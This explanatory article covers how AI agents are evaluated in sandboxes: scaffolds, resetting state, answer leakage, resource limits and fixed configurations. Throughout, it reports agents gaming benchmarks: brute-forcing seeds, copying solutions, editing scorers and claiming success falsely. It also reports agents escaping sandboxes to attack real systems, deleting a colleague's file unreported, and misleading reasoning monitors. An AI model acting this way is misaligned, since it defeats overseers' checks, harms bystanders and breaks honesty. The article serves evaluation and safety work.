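# System-Level Evaluation of AI Agents: Constraints, Tool Misuse, Planning Errors, Long Tasks and Recovery

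## The parts of an agent evaluation

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act over several steps. It can look things up, change records, run code, and choose its next action based on the results. A system-level evaluation tests the model and software together on a complete task, with limits on steps, time or money, and checks what the agent did. It examines whether the agent keeps to its constraints, misuses its tools, plans badly, performs reliably on long tasks, and recovers when a tool breaks.

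Historically, evaluators tested language models one answer at a time, with a prompt, a response and a rule for marking it. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead put models into eight interactive environments, including a computer terminal, a database and a web shop. It capped the number of turns and recorded why each attempt ended, such as an invalid action or reaching the turn limit. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added a simulated customer and a written company policy. It graded each conversation mainly by comparing the final database with the one a correct agent would have left. It also introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs at a task succeed.

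### The model and what surrounds it

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context, which may hold text, images or video, to an output. Such a function can output "I have refunded your order" without refunding anything. For the refund to happen, other software has to read the output, recognize part of it as a request, carry the request out, and call the model again with the result. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) say that a model needs at least memory, to carry information from one call to the next, and tools, to act on the environment. A tool is any operation the surrounding software offers the model, such as a web search, a shell command or a refund.

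The scaffold consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the control code that keeps the loop running. The model and the scaffold together make up the agent. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) splits each turn of the loop into five operations. The agent collects an observation from the environment, retrieves relevant information from its memory, and has the model propose an action. A checking step then accepts or rejects the action, and the scaffold executes accepted actions and updates the memory. The checking step is important in testing because it lets ordinary code stop a bad action before it has any effect.

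Writers disagree about what to call the software around the model. Many call it the "agent harness", although testers already used "harness" for the software that runs a test. In *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), de Macedo separates the two by timing. An agent harness controls the work while it happens, and an evaluation harness observes from outside and grades afterwards. This rule is a little too simple, since an evaluation harness that cuts an agent off at its twelfth tool call also acts during the work. Gertler and colleagues use "agent harness" for all of the software around the model and drop the distinction between scaffold and harness, arguing that a running agent keeps reassembling its own prompts and tool lists. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms and keeps "evaluation harness" separate. The least confusing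 convention is probably to say "scaffold" for the software around the model and "harness" for the software that runs the test.

### The test equipment

The harness starts the agent on a task, enforces the limits, records events and calls the grader. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source example. An evaluator gives it a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that works on each task and a "scorer" that marks the output. The solver can be a single model call or a complete agent scaffold, so the same software can contain both the scaffold being tested and the harness.

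An agent that runs commands or changes records also needs a sandbox, which is a safe, isolated environment that the evaluator can reset to a known state. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task from a fresh starting state. The budget is the set of limits on a run. For example, the UK AI Security Institute lets evaluators cap messages, time, cost and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The event log is the ordered record of the run, and the grader is the code, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and an event log a "transcript", while other authors call the log a "trace" or "trajectory".

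An evaluation protocol is the full set of decisions about tasks, prompts, settings and scoring, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, wrote that guidance for simpler automated tests and left agent evaluations out of scope. Much of the advice also applies to agents, but evaluating them raises further questions about reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration that do not arise in question-and-answer tests.

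### One run, step by step

In an invented example, similar in form to the retail tasks in τ-bench, an online shop uses an agent to handle support tickets. Ticket 902 comes from a customer whose kettle arrived cracked. The agent must read the refund policy, refund order 4471 and update the ticket, using at most 12 tool calls.

Before the run, the harness loads a fresh copy of the shop's database into the sandbox. In this copy, ticket 902 is open, order 4471 has no refund, and the same customer has another order, 4417, with no complaints. The payment service is a stand-in that moves no money. The harness then starts the agent with its standing instructions, the descriptions of six tools and the text of the task. It withholds the answer key, which describes the state of the database after a correct run. Yao and colleagues also withhold their task annotations from the agent.

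The model's first output is a request to read ticket 902. The scaffold checks that the request is well formed and runs the tool inside the sandbox. It adds the returned text to the context and calls the model again, while the harness logs the exchange and counts one call out of twelve. A good run continues like this:

| Call | Request | What the tool returns | Change in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
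| 1 | Read ticket 902 | The complaint, order number 4471, one attached photo | None |
| 2 | Read the policy on damaged goods | Refund within 30 days of delivery, to the original card, after opening the customer's photo to check the damage | None |
| 3 | Read order 4471 | One kettle, $38, delivered nine days ago, card ending 2206 | None |
| 4 | Open the photo | A kettle with a crack down one side | None |
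| 5 | Refund $38 to the card ending 2206 | Refund processed | One refund added |
| 6 | Update ticket 902 | Ticket resolved | New status and a note |

The agent then writes a closing message telling the customer that $38 is being refunded to the card, and stops. It has used half its budget of twelve calls. If it had asked for a thirteenth, the harness would have ended the run and the grader would have scored whatever state the agent had left.

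The event log holds much more than the table, including the full input and output of every model call, the exact arguments of every tool call, any errors, the time each step took, and the cost. Only two of the six calls changed the database, so a grader that checks only the final database has no direct evidence about the other four.

What the grader receives is the evaluator's choice. The simplest version for this task checks that the database contains exactly one new refund, for $38 on order 4471, that ticket 902 has the status "resolved", and that every other record is as it was. The last condition catches an agent that also refunds order 4417 by mistake. τ-bench adds a check on what the agent told the customer. Its score is a product,

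r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the answer key, r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, and each is otherwise 0. A run has to satisfy both to count. Anthropic sketches a fuller grader for a refund task: it checks the ticket and the refund, requires certain tool calls (one of them to verify the customer's identity), caps the conversation at ten turns, and has a language model judge the tone and whether the reply rests on the policy that the agent fetched.

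### Four runs behind one success rate

Now let the same agent attempt the task four times, with a grader that reads only the database.

| Run | Refund made? | Photo opened? | Ticket status | Closing message | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | Yes | Yes | Resolved | "Your refund is on its way" (true) | Pass |
| Success that broke a rule | Yes | No | Resolved | "Your refund is on its way" (true) | Pass |
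| Honest failure | No | Yes | Open, with a note for staff | "I could not issue the refund" (true) | Fail |
| False report of success | No | Yes | Resolved | "Your refund is on its way" (false) | Fail |

The success rate is 50%, but that figure doesn't capture most of what the shop would want to know. An agent whose runs were half clean successes and half honest failures would score 50%, and so would one whose runs were half rule-breaking successes and half false reports. The shop could deploy the first agent right away, with a person picking up the open tickets, but would be foolish to deploy the second at all.

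In the run that broke a rule, the agent refunded the kettle without opening the photo. The kettle was cracked, so the final database was correct, but an agent that skips the photo would also refund a fraudulent claim. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success: the agent reaches the correct end state while violating a mandatory constraint. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that, under their own scoring rule, an agent could earn full marks after returning an item without the customer's explicit confirmation. This gap exists because tools enforce only some of the rules. In τ-bench, a payment method missing from the customer's profile triggers an error, but the baggage allowance appears only in the policy text, so the agent has to apply it. The agent also has to apply the photo rule itself, because the refund tool works whether or not anyone has looked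 at the photo.

To catch such cases, Cao and colleagues sort an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and then compare them with one another and with the policy. For the kettle, that means checking whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy correctly to the customer, whether the $38 in its message matches the order record, and whether it made the refund call it mentions. An evaluator can answer these questions from a complete event log, but can't fully answer any of them from the final database.

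In both failed runs, the agent enters the wrong card and the refund tool rejects the call with an error. In the honest failure, the agent leaves the ticket open and tells the customer that the refund failed, while in the false report it closes the ticket and promises money that will never arrive. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, defines false success as a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts, and points out that a pass-or-fail reward does not distinguish it from honest failure. The difference matters greatly in practice because a member of staff will follow up on an open ticket, but a ticket marked "resolved" drops out of the queue, and the shop may hear nothing more until the customer complains again.

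It helps to judge the action and the report separately. *HINTBench* (2026) labels an unsupported tool, permission or parameter as one kind of error and a later claim that the failed action worked as another, which it marks at the step where the agent makes the claim. In the false report above, the wrong card is a slip that the tool caught. The message to the customer is a new error that the agent had the information to avoid.

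The four outcomes are a simplification. Some closing messages neither claim success nor admit failure, and Advani needed an "ambiguous" class for them. A run can also both break a rule and fail the task. A passing run can also contain a false report. In two runs in *EnvOpt* (2026), an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool refused. One agent admitted the error, and the other falsely claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later got permission and finished the job, and the grader gave them the same reward because it checked only the final state.

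### Why the unit is the whole system

The scaffold can change an agent's results even when the model stays the same. The model may not be the cause of the skipped photo, for example. The scaffold might shorten long documents to save space and cut the last paragraph of the policy, which contained the photo rule, so that the model never received it. Similarly, if the refund tool's error message reaches the model as an empty string, a false report becomes much easier to explain. The scaffold can also prevent failures. If it blocks every refund until the agent has opened the photo, that violation cannot occur with any model. If it looks up the card on file and corrects the rejected call, the honest failure becomes a success.

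Anthropic accordingly says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its scaffold working together, and Gertler and colleagues argue that benchmark scores belong to the pair, even when a leaderboard lists only the model. They divide the surrounding layer into eight components that can vary independently:

- planning and orchestration
- context and memory
- tool interfaces
- standing instructions
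- sandboxing
- permissions
- verification and logging
- runtime controls such as retries and timeouts

Sandboxing and permissions are both security measures, but they can fail separately. An agent that refunds an order without being asked has exceeded its authority, even if its sandbox is working perfectly. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Jarmak describes coding agents as "commonly evaluated as models but deployed as systems" and concludes from a large review that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

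To test the model alone, an evaluator could paste the policy and the order details into one prompt, ask whether the customer qualifies for a refund, and compare the answer with "yes". This tests whether the model can apply a written rule to a case, but not whether the agent would have found the policy, opened the photo, entered the right card, noticed the error and described the outcome truthfully. It also does not show how an early mistake affects later steps. An agent that reads the wrong order at call 3 may use the wrong amount in call 5 and make the wrong promise in its closing message.

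Some evaluators want to learn about the model itself. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools to work through complex problems over many turns. On that view, the scaffold is more like a measuring instrument than part of what is being measured. This is a reasonable aim, but the scaffold still affects the result, so the result holds for that model in that scaffold, and comparing two models requires some control over everything else. That control is difficult because, as Gertler and colleagues note, the layer around a model can change between releases, between runs, and even within a run when an agent edits its own tools.

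## Sandboxed environments: reset, isolation and resources

Much of that control has to come from the sandbox. A good sandbox starts every run from the same state, fixes the versions of software and data, keeps the answers out of the agent's reach, prevents the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it, and gives every agent the same computing resources. This is easy for the cracked kettle task, which needs only one small database and a payment service that moves no money. It is much harder when the agent has a command line, a web browser and ten hours to work.

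### Resetting state and freezing versions

Suppose the harness ran ticket 902 four times without reloading the shop's database. The first run refunds the kettle. The refund is already in the database when the second run starts, so the agent either passes without doing any work or refunds the customer twice. Only the first of the four grades comes from a real attempt. The usual remedy is to store an image, which is a snapshot of all the files and installed software, and build a new container from it for each run. A container is an isolated part of a computer that the harness can delete afterwards.

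A reset has to cover everything a run can change, including files, background processes, cached results and any memory the scaffold keeps between sessions. Leftover state can spoil a measurement even within one run. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 15 agent benchmarks and added some test cases. In one of the added cases, the harness warmed up the agent's code on the same inputs it later used for timing. The code stored its results during the warm-up, so the timer measured a lookup of about 0.009 milliseconds instead of the algorithm. Storing results is ordinary programming and broke no explicit rule. The harness was at fault because it should have changed the inputs or cleared the memory between the two phases.

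Freezing versions also keeps the environment the same over months. If a library update changes how a tool behaves, or the shop shortens its refund window, the task changes and the answer key may be wrong. An agent tested in December is then hard to compare with one tested in June.

Freezing an environment also preserves its faults. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent in one setup failed every spreadsheet task because a software import was missing. The agent also had a special function for reading files in restricted folders but no matching one for writing them. A success rate doesn't distinguish these failures from the agent's own mistakes.

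The best protection is to run a known solution through the environment before testing any agent. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 25 tasks in which agents try to improve scientific machine-learning models. They admitted a task only after reproducing the published result within a set tolerance, and for three of their 20 benchmarks they had to add a training pipeline missing from the original release. This work is slow, and large labs struggle with it too. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems.

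### Simulated tools or real applications

The evaluator also has to decide what the agent's tools connect to. A simulated tool is code written for the test. It accepts the same requests as the real service and computes a response from a small database, as the shop tools in τ-bench do. The same request from the same state always gets the same response, a reset takes moments, and thousands of simulations can run at once without affecting anyone.

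However, a simulated tool fails only in the ways its programmer thought of. A real payment service might time out after it has moved the money, or accept a refund and process it the next day. If the simulated version always responds immediately and correctly, the shop can't learn from a high score how the agent would handle those cases. A simulated tool may also reject a sensible approach that the real one would allow. Some simulated parts also don't replay exactly. For example, a customer played by a language model can phrase the same complaint differently each time, and an agent may steer the conversation in its own favor.

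Exact replay can make an environment predictable. In another of their test cases, Shao and colleagues used a task where a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The environment drew its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. One agent tried about 200,000 seeds until it found one that matched the first round. It then knew the best choice in every later round and scored a perfect 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for an honest strategy. Evaluators can avoid this problem and keep runs repeatable by drawing the seeds in secret, using the same ones for every agent, and recording them where agents can't read them.

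Using the real application solves the realism problem but creates others. The evaluator can install a private copy of a web shop or a code repository in a container, which keeps most of the real behavior and still allows a reset. But the copy has to be maintained, and real software has features that agents can exploit to pass without doing the task. In WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, the browser could open local files that revealed the task configuration. Shao and colleagues describe how, as benchmarks moved from fixed questions to simulators, containers and live feedback, each gain in realism also gave agents new ways to score without the intended skill.

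A live service is the most realistic choice, but the evaluator can't reset it. Pages change, sites go down, and the agent's actions have real effects. A live service makes sense mainly when it is part of what the evaluator wants to test, as with web research. A simulated shop is good enough, and far cheaper, for questions such as whether the agent opens the photo before refunding. Before deployment, the evaluator should also test the same agent on a copy of the shop's real software.

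### When answers leak in

CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for an agent solving a task with information that goes beyond both what the evaluator intended and what the realistic setting would offer. Web access alone doesn't meet the second condition, because programmers routinely look things up. However, an agent working on an old bug can often download a fix that wasn't available to programmers when the bug was new.

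GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, shows how many small openings one setup can have. Many of its tasks come with attached files, and a good share of them require browsing the web. Princeton audited its own scaffold for GAIA after using it in a study of reliability, and found three ways for the agent to reach the answers:

- **The input file.** Each task had a file that held the question and, to make grading easier, the correct answer. The scaffold gave the agent only the part it needed, but the agent also had access to the folder where the whole file sat. Princeton removed the answer from the file.
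- **The file path.** The scaffold passed attachments to the agent by their full location on disk, and the folder names included "gaia-benchmark". Princeton removed the benchmark's name from the path.
- **Online copies.** In many cases the agent went straight to a known public copy of the GAIA answers. Princeton blocked the common sites that host them.

The path contained no answers, but an agent that can identify the benchmark can search for them. The fix for online copies is the weakest of the three because it depends on a list of sites, and anyone can upload a copy to a site that isn't on the list. Cutting off the web would close the gap completely but make many of the tasks impossible. Serving stored copies of web pages would be a compromise, but it would no longer test the agent on the live web.

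Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured how much such leaks can raise scores on SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to make real software changes whose solutions are mostly public. Its audit found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. When Cursor sealed the code's version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

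If Opus retrieved 63% of its successful solutions, about 55 of its 87 points came from retrieval. But it lost only 14 points when Cursor closed the retrieval routes, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks anyway. The share of runs that used a shortcut therefore greatly overstates how much the shortcut raised the score. The leak also distorted the comparison between the two models by narrowing the gap from 19 points to 12.

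Audits of the same benchmark can also disagree widely. Shao and colleagues, also using Opus 4.8, examined 130 SWE-bench Pro runs they had flagged as suspicious and confirmed a misleading shortcut in only 14. The two audits may differ in what the agents could access and what counted as proof. It seems safest to treat any such rate as specific to its setup and auditing method.

### The AutoLab audit

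Shao and colleagues required a lot of proof. They break a failure into three steps: the protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the resulting score misleads. A language model judges each step from the event log, the submitted work and the grading record, and has to cite specific evidence for its verdict. Where a fair comparison exists, they measure the damage as

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

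where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. On 53 runs that people had also labeled, the judge found 29 of the 38 cases of copying and raised two false alarms, so its counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

Copying was most common in Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks from OpenAI. Of 494 passing runs, 331 had misleading scores, mostly because the agent found the source paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged a score of 0.850, compared with 0.403 for the others, though some of this gap may have causes other than access to the paper.

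AutoLab is a benchmark of 36 long research and engineering tasks. The audit found a usable shortcut in 24 of them.

| Where the shortcut was | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring process | 11 | A sorting program is timed five times on the same input |
| Files or settings the agent should not see | 8 | The test labels are in the agent's working environment |
| Publicly known answers | 4 | The best possible solution has already been published |
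| Predictable task construction | 1 | The test data always has the same shape |
| No shortcut found | 12 | |

The detailed audit supports only the claim that a shortcut was available in two-thirds of AutoLab tasks, not that agents cheated on all of them. The paper's abstract can give the wrong impression because it reports "exposures and reward hacking" together, in 66.7% of tasks. (Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.) In a task about finding an efficient sorting network, the agent submitted the published optimum, with no sign of a search, and received full marks. In a task about joining two tables quickly, the agent could read the expected match count and checksum but ignored them and wrote a real program. The sorting program in the table was also genuine.

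Agents often ignore the shortcuts, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcuts don't affect the score of an honest run. But they argue that a benchmark's validity can't depend on the current agent not taking them, so the protocol itself has to make the intended skill necessary. A benchmark can produce an accurate score today and still be broken, because people will use it on later agents that search more thoroughly. This seems right, and it is also practical, because moving an answer file once takes less work than checking every future run to see whether the agent opened it.

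The most useful fix is to keep the grader's files in a separate environment that the agent never enters. Zhong and colleagues first ran a pilot without this separation, giving agents 12 scientific tasks in their original repositories. In five of the tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation severely, for example by tuning on the test data, editing the scoring script or hardcoding outputs. In the final version, agents saw only training and validation data, and a separate agent ran the submitted work on the hidden test set. An auditing agent flagged none of these runs, and agents built on other models re-audited half of them with the same result. The researchers had also cleaned up the tasks and changed which ones they used, so isolation may not explain all of the improvement.

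### How often agents cheat

An easier measure is to tell agents not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this for the security company Dreadnode with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no special instruction, agents passed 41.5% of the time, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. A short instruction not to look up solutions didn't stop them. A harsher version, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned of automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even with the harsher version, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four the instructions led to more cheating. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. The instruction is therefore worth including, but it doesn't replace isolation.

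In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. It counts a run as cheating when the model goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads each run's reasoning and actions may miss cases. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit to cheating.

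In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a broader comparison of 20 models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

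A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

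The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is probably too small to mean much, but the difference between 1% and 60% clearly isn't noise. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't judge how tempting the shortcuts were. The measure also combines gaming the scorer with damage to bystanders, as in the storage example, so it doesn't estimate how much a model's benchmark scores are inflated. A low rate doesn't justify relaxing the sandbox. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at the same rate in an evaluation of 1,000 runs, somebody would have to find the roughly eight runs that involved cheating.

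### When agents get out

In July 2026 isolation failed in the other direction. OpenAI disclosed that during testing several of its models had reached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to InternetUA, the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Keeping answers out of a sandbox is therefore closely related to keeping agents inside it, because an agent that can't find the answers there has a reason to look elsewhere.

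Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. In September it published a longer assessment that added a fourth. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The models were attempting "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the agent must retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

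The open connection was the main cause, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened without it. Other parts of the test design made them worse. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway and deleted records. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

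A written scope might have helped a lot with Opus 4.7. When Anthropic restarted parts of that run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, was harder to stop. Making it clearer that the environment was real changed its behavior little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had described the first three incidents in July as closer to operational failures. After the longer analysis, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, dismissing signs that the internet was real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

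A prompt can't guarantee that a sandbox is closed, so the harness should check the connection before each run and stop the run from starting if it can reach the outside. Fictional targets need names that no real organization uses. Monitoring has to work during the run. The fourth incident dated from January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Monitoring also shouldn't depend too much on what the agent says, since the agent's claims don't alter a record of network traffic. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

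Some tests need the internet, so they can't run in a closed sandbox. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes Anthropic's own misconfigured tests from a UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorized actions there. Evaluators who allow such access have to rely on a stated scope, a list of permitted destinations and a monitor that can block an action before it takes effect.

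Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners and added a test in which a misconfigured exercise has no solution within its scope. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A well-isolated sandbox therefore makes it harder to learn what an agent would do when the consequences are real. I doubt there is a good way to avoid this problem, but isolating the sandbox is still much better than testing without isolation.

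### Memory and processor limits

The hardware a sandbox provides can change an agent's score, even when the sandbox is properly reset and isolated. Anthropic studied this effect in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* after its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors that mostly had nothing to do with the model.

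The cause was how the software enforced the limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software takes two numbers, a guaranteed amount and a ceiling above which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory could end a run that was going well. The official leaderboard used a system that tolerated such spikes.

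Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Resource ceiling | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No difference beyond noise |
| No ceiling | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mostly prevent crashes, and most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rises by almost 4 points while errors fall by only 1.6 points. Even if every rescued run had succeeded, the drop in errors would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic's explanation is that the extra resources let agents use approaches that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive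 tests.

One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some language models start by installing the standard data-science packages, which works under a generous memory limit but runs out of memory under a tight one before the agent has written any of its solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under either limit. Neither approach is wrong, so the memory limit partly determines which language model looks better. If the evaluation is meant to inform a deployment, it makes sense to use the memory limit the agent will have there.

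The effect is smaller on less demanding tasks. Anthropic varied memory alone on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, and the success rate was only 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the memory.

Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed resources and the resource ceiling separately, and setting them so that scores at the two ends differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount meets that test. Anthropic also suggests treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with skepticism unless the setups are documented and matched, because the effect of resource limits adds to the ordinary statistical uncertainty of 1 to 2 points. Some variation will remain even on identical hardware. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. It hasn't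 measured this properly, but spreading runs over several times and days should average some of it out.

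## Fixed agent configurations and fair comparison

Even on identical hardware, a comparison is unfair if the agent changes between runs. Suppose the online shop tests its refund agent in June and again in December, with the same tickets and the same sandbox, and the success rate falls from 80% to 70%. The shop's developers haven't changed their code, but the company serving the model may have replaced the model, a library may have changed the reasoning setting, or a busy server may be rejecting requests that the scaffold doesn't retry. The shop can work out which of these happened only if it recorded the agent's full configuration in June.

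### What to pin and publish

Pinning a setting means holding it at a known value for every run. Evaluators need to pin and publish at least eight settings before anyone else can repeat a comparison.

| Setting | What to publish | What an unnoticed change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and provider | The dated version, the company serving it, and the numerical precision of its weights | A different model runs under the old name |
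| Reasoning setting | The effort level and, if known, the token limit behind it | The model reasons for more or less time before each action |
| Prompts | The full standing instructions, task text and worked examples | A reworded rule makes the agent give up sooner |
| Tool list | Names, descriptions, arguments and return formats | An agent without the photo viewer can't follow the photo rule |
| Memory handling | What carries over between calls, and what the scaffold cuts or summarizes when space runs out | The refund policy drops out of a long conversation |
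| Retry rules | Which errors trigger another attempt, how often, and after what wait | A rejected request counts as a wrong answer |
| Scaffold version | The exact version of the code and its libraries | An update changes how the scaffold reads tool requests |
| Limits | Caps on steps, tokens, time and money | A lower cap ends runs that were about to succeed |

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) encountered several of these changes in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), a large Princeton-led comparison of agents. The hosting company Together AI began serving an updated version of the model DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day the update came out. An evaluator who tested one scaffold before that day and another after it would have credited the second scaffold with whatever the new weights contributed.

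A change of this kind can even happen within a single run. By default, OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, could answer one call with a copy of the model stored at 4-bit precision and the next with an 8-bit copy. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can alter its output, so evaluators have to pin the provider as well as the model.

Reasoning settings are hard to compare because companies define them differently. LiteLLM, a library that lets one scaffold call many companies' models, translated "high" effort into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose what its levels mean. LiteLLM also recognized reasoning models by OpenAI's o-series names, so it had to be updated before anyone could use GPT-5's reasoning through it.

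Retry rules matter because providers limit how many requests a customer can send. If an agent neither repeats a rejected request nor reports the error, the harness records a wrong answer. If an agent would otherwise solve 60 of 100 tasks, but one run in ten fails this way regardless of task difficulty, its expected score drops to 54. An equally good agent whose provider rejected no requests would still be expected to score 60.

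Prompts can also conflict with each other. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold in HAL told them to return an answer and mark a separate field as false. Models sometimes put their reasons for not answering in the answer field, which lowered their scores.

An evaluator can download an open-weight model and keep it unchanged, but a closed model's provider can change it. For closed models, the best substitute is probably to log the date, provider and reported version of every call, and to rerun a small set of familiar tasks before each batch. An evaluator comparing two agents can alternate their runs over the same few days so that a hidden change affects both.

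Scaffolds can't stay fixed indefinitely either. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a request option that many scaffolds relied on, so their developers had to update the code before testing the new models.

### The HAL study

Kapoor and colleagues built HAL because few comparable results existed. Earlier evaluations had run four or more of their chosen models in the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks. They picked the nine benchmarks from a survey of 30, according to the conference version of the study (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). The tasks cover web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. The nine models range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4.1, which cost 150 times as much per input token.

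The HAL harness treats an agent as a function that takes a task and returns an answer, so evaluators can combine scaffolds and benchmarks without rewriting either. It runs tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours, and logs every model call and its cost. The study included 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000, but there wasn't enough money to repeat most of the evaluations, so most results have no error bars. One of the programming benchmarks has only 50 tasks, so each task is worth two points. Small gaps between HAL scores are therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

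The study's best-known scaffold result comes from Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites. GPT-5 cost $171 to run in SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in Browser-Use, a browser automation framework. The second agent cost about nine times as much, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The leaderboard on Princeton University's *HAL* site has the cheaper agent ahead, at 42.3% to 40.0%.

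Kapoor and colleagues present this as evidence of how much scaffolds matter, but the two agents also use different models, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Better evidence from the same benchmark is that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would have unintentionally favored one company's models.

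HAL also compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a generalist scaffold that uses the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The specialized scaffold beat the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

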